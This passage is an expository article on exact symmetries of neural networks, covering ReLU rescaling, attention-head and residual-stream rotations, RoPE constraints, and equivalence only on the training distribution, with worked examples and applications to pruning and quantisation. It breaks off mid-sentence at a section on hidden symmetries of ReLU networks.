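# Exact symmetries of neural networks and equivalence only on the training distribution

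## What it means for two networks to compute the same function

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets and anyone who has the file can edit. Many different settings of the weights give the same function, so changing the weights need not change the output. Some changes leave the output the same on every possible input, which a line or two of algebra can prove. Other changes leave it the same on the inputs that somebody checked but may alter it on any other input. Nobody can tell these two kinds of change apart from test results alone. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer from a network's good behaviour on a test how it will behave elsewhere, or to work out how it operates from its weights.

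### Layers, activations and data

Most networks compute in layers. A layer multiplies its input vector x (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of further weights b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry. The result, σ(Wx + b), is the layer's activation for that input, and it becomes the input to the next layer. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Layers before the last are called hidden layers, and each entry of a hidden layer's activation comes from one hidden unit, or neuron. The last layer often has no σ.

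*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) includes a network small enough to run by hand, with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1), and the outputs are 2h₁ − h₂ + 2 and −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2. For the input (1, 0), the sums inside the two ReLUs are −1 and 2, so the hidden activations are (0, 2) and the output is (0, −2). The network's twelve weights, counting the constant terms, determine its output for every pair of input numbers. In general, f(x; θ) denotes the output at input x of a network with weights θ.

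Training adjusts θ to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over many examples. The usual theory treats the examples as independent draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Its support is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. More exactly, a point is in the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. For discrete inputs such as strings of text, the support is the set of inputs with positive probability. A test set is a finite number of further draws, usually from the same distribution. An off-distribution input is one of a kind that the distribution does not produce.

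### Grades of sameness

Two settings of the weights, θ and θ₀, are exactly equivalent if f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) for every input x that the architecture accepts. Shen (2023) calls this functional equivalence in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*.

Weaker definitions require the two networks to agree only on a stated domain, such as all images close to a given collection. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of an engineer who wants to replace an image classifier with a smaller and faster one. Two different networks will hardly ever give the same label on every conceivable image, so the more practical specification there covers only images that differ slightly in brightness from those in a finite set. Other definitions require agreement on the support of a distribution or, weaker still, on a finite sample from it.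 Under both of these, the networks are equivalent on the data, meaning that their outputs match on a stated set or distribution of inputs but may differ elsewhere.

The notions of equivalence so far can be ordered by strength, because agreement on a set of inputs implies agreement on every subset. Exact equivalence implies agreement on every domain. Agreement on a domain implies agreement on the support of a distribution if the domain contains that support, and agreement on the support implies agreement on every sample from the distribution. In each case, agreement on the smaller set does not guarantee agreement on the larger one.

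Instead of equal outputs, one can require outputs that differ by less than some tolerance ε, and this can be combined with any choice of inputs. A tolerance is useful because computers round, so two formulas that are equal over the real numbers can differ in their last digits on a chip. Even one fixed set of weights can give slightly different numbers from run to run, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes low-level routines that make a language model's results reproducible bit for bit between training and use. But closeness within a tolerance is not transitive, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out. If three networks output 0, 0.06 and 0.12 on some input and ε is 0.1, each is close enough to the next, but the first and last are too far apart. Each edit in a series can therefore pass a comparison with the previous version while the final network differs from the original by more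 than ε. The tolerance also doesn't fit into a single ranking with the other grades of equivalence, because one can have closeness on every input or exact agreement on a sample, and neither implies the other.

Another option for classifiers is to compare only the top-ranked answer. Output scores of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) then count as the same.

Equal average loss is the weakest grade of equivalence. Suppose that inputs are numbers spread evenly between 1 and 2, the desired output is always 0, and the test set consists of the inputs 1 and 2. Network A computes ReLU(2 − x) and network B computes ReLU(x − 1). On the test set, A outputs 1 and 0, while B outputs 0 and 1. The two networks each have an average squared error of ½ on the test set and ⅓ over the whole distribution. But they disagree on both test inputs, and as x increases from 1 to 2, A's output falls while B's rises.

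Three more networks fill in the grades between:

| Network | x = 1 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Shares with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ReLU(2 − x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| B: ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | average loss only |
| C: A + ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | outputs on the test set |
| D: A + ReLU(x − 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | outputs on the whole support |
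| E: 2·ReLU(1 − x/2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | outputs on every input |

All five networks fit one architecture with four hidden units, where any units a network does not need have zero weights. C matches A on both test inputs but has a bump between them, and its average loss over the distribution is ⅔, twice that of A. D matches A everywhere between 1 and 2 but differs from it beyond 2.

Networks that compute different functions can have the same loss for more than one reason. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes weight changes that preserve the loss on each example from those that preserve only an average over the distribution. Its example of the first kind is a linear network whose loss depends only on inner products between pairs of outputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes them but preserves every inner product. For the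 second kind, it replaces a linear map W with WM⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix that leaves the mean input fixed. The mean output stays the same, but the output on an individual input can change a great deal.

### The behavioural loss

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to count how many ways there are to change a network's weights without changing what it computes. Counting settings with the same training loss would have mixed in networks like B. They therefore compared each candidate with the original network instead of with the desired outputs. For original weights θ₀ and a dataset of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the behavioural loss of θ is

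B(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − f(xᵢ; θ₀)‖²,

the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. On the two test inputs above, B has a behavioural loss of (1 + 1)/2 = 1 relative to A. For C, D and E it is zero.

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is, so zero behavioural loss means identical outputs on every input in the dataset. Identical outputs give identical training loss, whatever the desired outputs are. Identical training loss implies identical outputs only in special cases, such as when both networks match every target exactly and so have zero squared error. Real networks rarely fit that well, and language models cannot, since the same opening words have many possible continuations. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution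 differs from another, which is also zero only when the two are identical.

The same quantity can be defined for a whole distribution by replacing the average over a dataset with an expected value. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, used its square root as a distance between networks and stated that it weights inputs by how often they occur in the data, not uniformly over all possible inputs. In their experiments with an image classifier, a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance to within a few per cent. A sample of that size reveals much less about rare inputs. If two networks agree except on one input in a million, where their outputs differ by 10, the expected squared difference is 0.0001, and a sample of 500 inputs will miss the disagreement more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

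If the expected difference between two ReLU networks is exactly zero, they agree on the whole support of the distribution. ReLU networks are continuous, so if two of them differed at some point of the support, they would also differ in a small neighbourhood of it. That neighbourhood has positive probability, so the expected difference would be positive. The networks can still differ outside the support. If the added term ReLU(x − 2) in network D is multiplied by 1,000, the output at x = 3 becomes 1,000, but the behavioural loss relative to A is still zero on both the test set and the distribution.

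### Algebra and data

E and A compute the same function on every input because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so halving the weights into a hidden unit and doubling the weight out of it cancel. The same rescaling works in any ReLU network, and so does renumbering the hidden units of a layer. An exact symmetry is a transformation like these, determined by the architecture, that leaves the output unchanged on every input. Exact equivalence is broader, since two settings of the weights may compute the same function even if no exact symmetry relates them.

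D equals A between 1 and 2 only because no input exceeds 2, so inputs above 2 would break the equality. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives a general construction whose formula depends explicitly on the data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, a batch of k inputs, and more than k hidden units. One unit's weights can be changed in any way, and the output weights of k other units are then recomputed to keep the network's output on those k inputs the same. The new weights contain the inverse of the matrix of activations that the k compensating units produce on the batch, so the construction works only where that inverse exists. A different batch generally requires different weights. Null-space edits, which change a layer only along directions orthogonal to the activations recorded on some dataset, depend on the data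 in the same way. The rescaling of E does not depend on the data.

Exact equivalence can thus follow from the weights and architecture alone, while equivalence on the data always concerns particular inputs. Agreement on a stated domain is an intermediate case. A proof can establish it without sampling, but only for inputs in that domain.

### What "every input" means for a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The generated text can vary from run to run because the software usually picks tokens at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities themselves are computed deterministically, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes, so the output to compare is the next-token distribution. Two models that give the same next-token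 distribution after every sequence also give every longer text the same probability, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Two models that only produce the same text when the software always picks the most likely token agree on which token ranks first, but may agree on nothing else.

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, describe the training data as sequences that we imagine to be independent draws from a distribution over all token sequences. "Every input" means every one of those sequences up to the model's maximum length, whether or not it makes sense. There are finitely many, but far too many to test. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens (*Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models*, 2026), which allows about 8 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences. DeepSeek-AI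 trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, and a corpus of that length contains at most 33 trillion three-token stretches, about 250 times fewer. That model accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. With the gpt-oss vocabulary, the number of sequences of that length has about 5.3 million digits.

Some of these sequences can never occur in the training data. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces one fixed sequence for each text, though other sequences may spell the same text. In a toy example from *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024), the vocabulary is "c", "a", "t", "at" and "cat". The tokenizer always cuts "catt" into "cat" and "t". The sequences "c", "at", "t" and "c", "a", "t", "t" also spell it, but no tokenized corpus contains them. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*,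 Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that the fraction of sequences that are canonical, meaning that the tokenizer could produce them, shrinks exponentially with length. Models still accept noncanonical sequences as input and assign them small positive probabilities as output. Two language models could therefore agree on every sequence the tokenizer can produce and still differ on "c", "at", "t".

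## Weight changes that preserve the output on every input

Most exact symmetries of neural networks follow one pattern: transform what a layer computes, then undo the transformation in the next set of weights. Take a network with one hidden layer, W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and suppose that M and M′ are invertible matrices with σ(Mz) = M′σ(z) for every vector z. Replace W₁ with MW₁, b₁ with Mb₁, and W₂ with W₂M′⁻¹. The new network computes

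W₂M′⁻¹σ(MW₁x + Mb₁) + b₂ = W₂M′⁻¹M′σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

which is the original function. No step uses any property of x, so the equality holds on every input. Zhao and colleagues state this as a general proposition. It also applies to any two adjacent layers of a deeper network, because the layers after them receive the same numbers as before.

The choice of M depends on what is between the two weight matrices. If the matrices multiply each other directly, any invertible M works. A nonlinear function applied to each entry separately between them rules out nearly all invertible matrices.

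### Hidden units

Applying the same function σ to every entry of a vector gives the same result whether one reorders the entries before or after, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z) for any permutation matrix P. Setting M = M′ = P therefore renumbers the hidden units. Each unit keeps its incoming weights, constant term and outgoing weights, and only its place in the list changes. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof for language models, where every block of hidden units can have its own permutation. A layer of m units has m! orderings. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, such a layer has 3,072 units, according to *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026), so the number of orderings has more than 9,000 digits. But no continuous path of renumberings connects one ordering to another, so permutations add no free directions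 in weight space.

With ReLU, M can also be a diagonal matrix with positive entries, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, as in network E. For example, multiplying the incoming weight and constant term of the unit 3·ReLU(2x − 1) by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 gives 0.75·ReLU(8x − 4), which has the same output for every x. If x is at most ½, neither ReLU receives a positive input, so both outputs are 0. If x is above ½, the outputs are 3(2x − 1) and 0.75(8x − 4), which both equal 6x − 3.

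If we multiply the incoming weight in 3·ReLU(2x − 1) by c and divide the outgoing weight by c, we must also multiply the constant term by c. With c = 4, leaving the constant at −1 gives 0.75·ReLU(8x − 1), which is 5.25 at x = 1, where the original is 3. The factor c must also be positive, since c = −1 gives −3·ReLU(1 − 2x), which is 0 at x = 1.

Since c can be any positive number, each ReLU unit has one free direction. In the example, the equivalent settings of the incoming weight, constant term and outgoing weight form the curve (2c, −c, 3/c). A straight step along the tangent to this curve changes the unit's output. Starting from c = 1, a step of size t (less than 1) leads to (2 + 2t, −1 − t, 3 − 3t), where the unit computes 3(1 − t²)·ReLU(2x − 1). With t = 0.1, the output shrinks by 1 per cent.

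Tanh, common in older networks, has a different symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit leaves the output unchanged: 3·tanh(2x − 1) = −3·tanh(1 − 2x). A layer of m tanh units has 2ᵐ sign patterns, and combining them with the reorderings gives 2ᵐ·m! weight settings that compute the same function.

Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU has neither the scaling nor the sign symmetry, so renumbering the hidden units is the only symmetry left, as Theus, Cabodi and colleagues explain in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025). The gated blocks of the Llama family of models do have a scaling symmetry. Each hidden unit in these blocks multiplies two numbers, one that has passed through a nonlinear function (the gate) and one that depends linearly on the input. Kim points out in *Same Function, Different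 Gradients* (2026) that multiplying the weights of the linear part by c and the outgoing weights by 1/c, while leaving the gate alone, doesn't change the output.

### Attention heads

Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token of its input. Blocks of hidden units process each token's vector separately, and attention blocks between them move information from token to token. An attention block contains several heads and adds up their outputs. Each head multiplies the vector xᵢ of token i by three matrices to get a query W_Q xᵢ, a key W_K xᵢ and a value W_V xᵢ. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is token i's score for token j. The softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head averages the value vectors using these weights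 and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O.

No nonlinear function is applied between the query and the key, so the score is (W_K xⱼ)ᵀ(W_Q xᵢ) = xⱼᵀ(W_KᵀW_Q)xᵢ, which depends on the weights only through the product W_KᵀW_Q. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with S⁻ᵀW_K, where S⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse, leaves this product unchanged, because W_KᵀS⁻¹SW_Q = W_KᵀW_Q. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have the score 3 + 2 = 5. If S adds the second entry of the query to the first, the query becomes (3, 2). S⁻ᵀ then subtracts the first entry of the key from the second, so the key becomes (3, −2) and the score is still 9 − 4 = 5. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that if the queries and keys have biases (constant terms), the query bias must also be multiplied by S and the key bias by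 S⁻ᵀ.

The value and output matrices can also be changed without affecting the output. Replacing W_V with SW_V and W_O with W_OS⁻¹, for any invertible S, leaves the product W_OW_V unchanged. The output depends only on this product and the attention weights, because the attention weights are scalars and W_O can therefore be applied to each value vector before averaging. S can differ from the matrix used for the queries and keys, and each head can have its own pair of these matrices.

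Reordering the heads also preserves the output, provided that each head's four matrices move together, because the order of terms in a sum does not matter. Kozyra and Bronstein found that an earlier scheme for representing networks as graphs did not record which head an entry belonged to. It therefore treated some relabellings as harmless even though they mixed entries from different heads and changed the function.

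The softmax also has a symmetry, because its output stays the same when the same number δ is added to all of a token's scores. This multiplies every exponential, and their sum, by e^δ, which cancels in the division. Adding a bias b to every key therefore has no effect, since it adds the same number qᵢ·b to all of token i's scores, where qᵢ is the token's query. Morrow trained small transformers with several optimisers and found that the derivative of the loss with respect to the key bias was zero up to rounding in every case. The value bias is also redundant. Because the attention weights add up to 1, it adds the constant vector W_O b_V to every token's result, and the block's output bias can supply that vector instead.

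A language model also ends with a softmax. Its last matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the product of a row with the final vector x is that token's raw score, or logit. Adding the same vector g to every row changes every logit by g·x, which does not change the next-token probabilities. This is an exact symmetry if the output is defined as the probabilities, but not if it is defined as the logits. It generally fails in models that use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors, because the shift then changes those vectors too.

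### Rotation of the residual stream

Each block of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Each block reads from the stream through some matrices and writes to it through others. The network normalises the vector before each read. Many recent models do this with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale.

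Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues proved in *SliceGPT* (2024) that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the output. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix (QᵀQ = I), which is a rotation or a reflection. Multiplying a vector by Q preserves its length. If we ignore the learned scales for now, RMSNorm only divides a vector by a multiple of its length, so RMSNorm(Qx) = Q·RMSNorm(x). Software adds a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero. *GLF-Q* (2026) shows that the equality still holds, because the constant is added to a multiple of the squared length, which Q does not change.

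The rest of the proof follows the computation from start to finish:

1. Multiply every token's initial vector by Q. The stream now starts as Qx instead of x.
2. Multiply each matrix W that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the right. After normalisation the block receives Qn instead of n, and WQᵀQn = Wn, so it computes the same internal values as before.
3. Multiply each matrix that writes to the stream, and its bias, by Q on the left. The block now adds Qz instead of z, and Qx + Qz = Q(x + z). The stream is again the rotated version of the original, ready for the next block.
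4. Multiply the last matrix of the network by Qᵀ on the right, which removes the rotation and gives the original logits.

Every block adds to the same stream, so all of them must use the same Q, from the initial token vectors to the last matrix. *ARO* (2026) describes this as a coupling across the entire network, unlike a change of basis inside a head, which affects only that head. Adding a rotation to the path that carries the stream past each block would change the architecture, but according to *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), it would allow each block to have its own rotation.

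The learned scales would break step 2. The vector x = (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by its length normalises it to (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn sends x to (−4, 3), which normalises to (−0.8, 0.6), the quarter turn of (0.6, 0.8). But if a learned scale doubles the first entry after normalisation, the rotated input gives (−1.6, 0.6), while a quarter turn of the original result (1.2, 0.8) gives (−0.8, 1.2). *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, avoids the problem by multiplying the scales into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. That step is also exact, since a scaling followed by a matrix is another matrix.

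Some models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. This removes the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation that moves this direction does not commute with the normalisation. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* keeps only the rotations that leave the all-ones vector fixed. Ashkboos and colleagues instead merge the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the scales into the matrices that read from it. The resulting network uses RMSNorm and computes the same function, and any Q can be applied to it without changing its output.

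### Rotary embeddings and grouped queries

The attention scores defined above depend on the tokens but not on their order, so a transformer needs another way to represent position. One method adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first block. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that fixed position vectors of this type preserve the symmetries of attention, because the proofs hold for any vectors that enter the head.

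Most recent language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which divides the D entries of each query and key into D/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates each point by an angle equal to the token's position times a frequency specific to that plane. The score of two tokens at distance n becomes kᵀRₙq, where the matrix Rₙ rotates each plane by n times its frequency and so differs from one distance to the next.

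Multiplying the queries by A and the keys by B preserves the score for every query and key only if BᵀRₙA = Rₙ at every distance n. At n = 0 the rotation is the identity, so Bᵀ = A⁻¹. The condition at the other distances is then A⁻¹RₙA = Rₙ, so A must commute with every Rₙ. Since the planes turn at different frequencies, A cannot mix them. Within one plane, the only invertible matrices that commute with the rotations are scaled rotations, with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). That leaves two free numbers in each of D/2 planes, or D in total instead of D². *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) and *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) describe the same reduced group.

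The earlier query (1, 2) and key (3, 1) illustrate the failure. At a distance where the plane has made a quarter turn, the query becomes (−2, 1) and the score is −6 + 1 = −5. The transformed query (3, 2) becomes (−2, 3), and its score with the transformed key (3, −2) is −6 − 6 = −12. The two networks' scores match at distance zero, where a token attends to itself, but differ at other distances.

RoPE also removes the freedom to change the key bias. The bias now adds bᵀRₙq to the score, which varies with the distance between query and key, so the softmax no longer cancels it. The value and output matrices can still be changed in the same ways as before, because RoPE applies only to queries and keys.

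Many models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. If S⁻ᵀ multiplies a shared key matrix, the same S must multiply every query matrix in the group. Likewise, a change of basis in the shared value matrix must be offset in every output matrix in the group. Morrow therefore counts the free directions per group instead of per head. A single head can be swapped only with heads in its own group, but whole groups can be swapped with each other.

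### Counting the free directions

In a transformer whose residual stream has E entries, an attention head of width D has four matrices of DE weights each, or 4DE weights in total. A matrix S has D² entries, and if W_Q has rank D, different choices of S give different matrices SW_Q. The query and key weights therefore have D² independent directions of change that preserve the output, and the value and output weights have D² more. These 2D² directions are a fraction D/(2E) of the head's 4DE. If H heads divide the stream evenly, so that D = E/H, the fraction is 1/(2H). Morrow concludes that splitting attention into more heads wastes fewer weights.

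Each attention head in GPT-2 Small has width 64, and the residual stream has 768 entries. The head's matrices have 4 × 64 × 768 = 196,608 weights and 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions, or one for every 24 weights. The key and value biases add 64 free directions each, for a total of 8,320. A head of the same size with RoPE and no biases would have 64² + 64 = 4,160 free directions.

The savings add up in larger models. Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 64 query heads of width 128 in 8 groups, and it uses RoPE. The free directions in one attention layer of that size are:

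| Matrices | 64 independent heads | 8 groups | 8 groups with RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 1,048,576 | 131,072 | 1,024 |
| Value and output | 1,048,576 | 131,072 | 131,072 |

Rotating the residual stream adds E(E − 1)/2 directions, counted once for the whole network. For a stream of E = 64 × 128 = 8,192 entries, that is 33,550,336 directions.

These numbers are all lower limits on a particular network's freedom, because special weight values create further exact equivalences. One example is a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero.

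### Rounding

Rounding can make these equalities approximate on a computer, but some symmetries remain exact. Multiplying by 4 only changes the exponent of a binary floating-point number, so 3·ReLU(2x − 1) and 0.75·ReLU(8x − 4) normally agree to the last bit. A factor of 3 could cause small differences. Renumbering hidden units can also cause them, because it changes the order in which the next layer adds up its inputs. For example, in standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

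Kim tested trained transformers by scaling some of each head's matrices by c and their partners by 1/c. None of the classifiers' labels changed. In all but one of the tests on language models, the most likely next token never changed either. The exception was a test on the queries and keys in layer 9 of GPT-2-large, where it changed in 0.0492 per cent of cases. Rounding moves each score only slightly, so the top token probably changes only when two candidates have almost equal scores. A bit-for-bit comparison would still reject some transformations that are mathematically exact.

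### Later training, pruning and quantisation

Two networks that compute the same function can diverge when the same procedure modifies both. For example, training adjusts each weight according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, and these derivatives can differ between the two networks. At x = 2, both versions of the ReLU unit output 9. The derivatives of the output with respect to the outgoing weight, incoming weight and constant term are 3, 6 and 3 for 3·ReLU(2x − 1), but 12, 1.5 and 0.75 for 0.75·ReLU(8x − 4). A small step of gradient descent changes the output roughly in proportion to the sum of the squared derivatives, which is 54 for the first version and about 147 for the second. With the same data and learning rate, the second version's output therefore changes about 2.7 times as much.

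Kim found larger ratios in attention layers. In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling the heads changed no predictions, but one gradient step then changed the products of paired matrices 10 to 23 times as much, to first order.

This is the effect of a single idealised step, and it may matter less over a whole training run. Morrow trained a small transformer on Shakespeare's text for 5,000 steps with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts each weight's step size. Every 200 steps, a modified run replaced the query and key matrices with an equivalent pair of balanced size, choosing the pair closest to the current weights. The replacements left the overall loss unchanged. The two results don't conflict, because Morrow's changes were probably gentler than Kim's and AdamW's adaptive steps offset some differences in scale.

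Morrow's runs also show that ordinary training can move a network along its symmetries. The loss does not change in these directions, so the gradient has no component along them. In the limit of infinitely small gradient steps, the matrix W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ therefore stays constant. In the runs, plain stochastic gradient descent kept the size of this matrix nearly constant. AdamW did not, and some of its updates had components along the symmetry directions almost as large as the maximum Morrow expected from theory.

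Pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, can produce a much more visible difference. A common method removes the attention heads with the smallest gradients. Kim applied it to a version of the language model ELECTRA that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and to a rescaled copy that made identical predictions. The method removed 22 heads from each, but four of the 22 differed. After pruning, the original classified 50.92 per cent of reviews correctly, about as good as guessing, and the copy 94.84 per cent. That was the largest gap among 14 such tests. Balancing the sizes of paired matrices before pruning made the method choose the same heads in every test, although that choice could still be a bad one.

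Engineers use this dependence deliberately. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate a network's stream to align its axes with the directions in which the activations vary most, then delete the axes with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. They removed up to 25 per cent of the weights of Llama-2-70B while keeping 99 per cent of its performance on tasks without task-specific training. The rotation preserves the output exactly on every input, even though it was chosen using data, but the deletion is an approximation that relies on future activations resembling the observed ones. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same invariance, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) looks for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to approximate with compact formulas.

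Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits by rounding each to one of a few levels, and the largest entry often sets the spacing between levels. With 15 levels, from −7 to 7 times the spacing, the vector (14, 0.9) needs a spacing of 2 and becomes (14, 0), an error of 0.9. Rotating the original vector by 45 degrees gives about (9.26, 10.54). The spacing falls to about 1.5, the rounded vector is about (9.03, 10.54), and the error is 0.23. Rotating back does not change the size of the error. *QuaRot* uses rotations to spread out unusually large activations, and its 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B keeps 99 per cent of the original's performance on test tasks. *GaugeQuant* (2026) instead learns which rotations to use. It rotates the values and outputs but not the queries and keys, because RoPE leaves too few free directions there to help.

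The choice among equivalent networks matters more when they are quantised to fewer bits. *DFRot* (2024) compares rotating Llama models with a random orthogonal matrix and with a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same absolute value. Both rotations preserve the function exactly before quantisation. With 8-bit activations, both gave large improvements over standard quantisation, but with 4-bit activations the Hadamard version was clearly better. The difference came from a small number of tokens with extremely large activations, and it disappeared when those tokens were kept at 16-bit precision.

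## Whether the known symmetries are the only exact ones

Suppose two ReLU networks have the same architecture but different weights, and no renumbering or rescaling of hidden units turns one into the other. We can conclude that they compute different functions only if no other exact equivalence relates them. Other equivalences do exist. For every x,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x).

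Both sides are 0 when x is negative, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. The incoming weights are 1 and 1 on the left but −1 and −1 on the right, so rescaling the units by positive factors cannot turn one side into the other. The two sides are equal because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, which means that flipping the sign of a unit's input changes its output by a linear term. Here the two linear terms cancel except for a constant, which the output bias corrects. If the second unit's outgoing weight were −1.1 instead of −1, the linear terms would not cancel.

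This equivalence depends on particular weights, so it isn't a symmetry of the architecture. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, considered rules that turn every weight setting of an architecture into one with the same function. They proved that if such a rule is quasianalytic, meaning smooth enough that its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere, then it is a fixed renumbering combined with positive rescalings. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks whose hidden layers all have at least two units or channels. In this sense the known symmetries of these networks are the only exact ones. A particular network can still have further equivalents, so whether it is identifiable has to be checked for each network. A network is identifiable if every weight setting of the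 same architecture with the same function differs from it only by the known symmetries.

### Tanh networks

Mathematicians largely answered this question for tanh networks in the 1990s. As Grillo and Montúfar (2026) recount in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Sussmann (1992) traced redundancy in such networks to superfluous units and gave conditions under which the smallest network for a function has unique weights. Fefferman (1994) gave conditions under which the output of a tanh network determines both its architecture and its weights. In both results, the weights are unique up to renumbering and the sign flips described earlier. For example, a network that computes 2·tanh(x) + 3·tanh(x) has a superfluous unit, since a single unit with outgoing weight 5 computes the same function, as do two units with any outgoing weights that add up to 5.

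The question is harder for ReLU networks. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that identities within a single layer, like the one used in the opening example, cannot account for all equivalences, because some span at least three layers. The paper determines which symmetries are complete for deep ReLU networks, using a logic in which truth values can be any number from 0 to 1. An explicit description of all the weight settings that compute a given function is still missing, and Grillo and Montúfar list it as a major open problem.

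### Reading the weights from the bends

A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, and its slope can change only where some unit switches on or off. The inputs at which a unit switches form its boundary. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer unit's boundary is a straight line. Boundaries of second-layer units bend where they cross those lines. For example, if h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), the unit ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) has a boundary that runs along x₂ = 1 for negative x₁, follows x₁ + x₂ = 1 from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and continues along x₁ = 1 for negative x₂. It bends at the two axes, which are the boundaries of h₁ and h₂.

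The bends show which units are in the first layer, and the position of a first-layer line gives that unit's incoming weights and constant term up to a common factor. Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this to recover a network's weights from its outputs. Their method requires the boundaries of every two units in adjacent layers to cross. It also requires the slope of the output to change across every boundary, at least near the crossings, so that each boundary can be detected. Grillo and Montúfar point out that the method proves uniqueness only among networks that meet the same conditions. It also leaves the signs of units in the last hidden layer undetermined, as in the opening example. Grillo and Montúfar attribute the observation that this example matters for the method to Ramakrishnan's *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*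 (2026), which contains a case of this type.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, considered architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before. For each, they constructed a network whose only equivalents are its renumberings and rescalings. According to Grillo and Montúfar, the proof rules out other equivalents only among generic weight settings, which exclude coincidences such as three boundary lines meeting at one point or weights that cancel as in the opening example. The excluded settings have zero volume in weight space, but an equivalent network could have one of them.

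### Four sources of hidden symmetries

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetry" for any exact equivalence beyond renumbering and rescaling. They describe four mechanisms that produce whole continuous families of equivalent weights:

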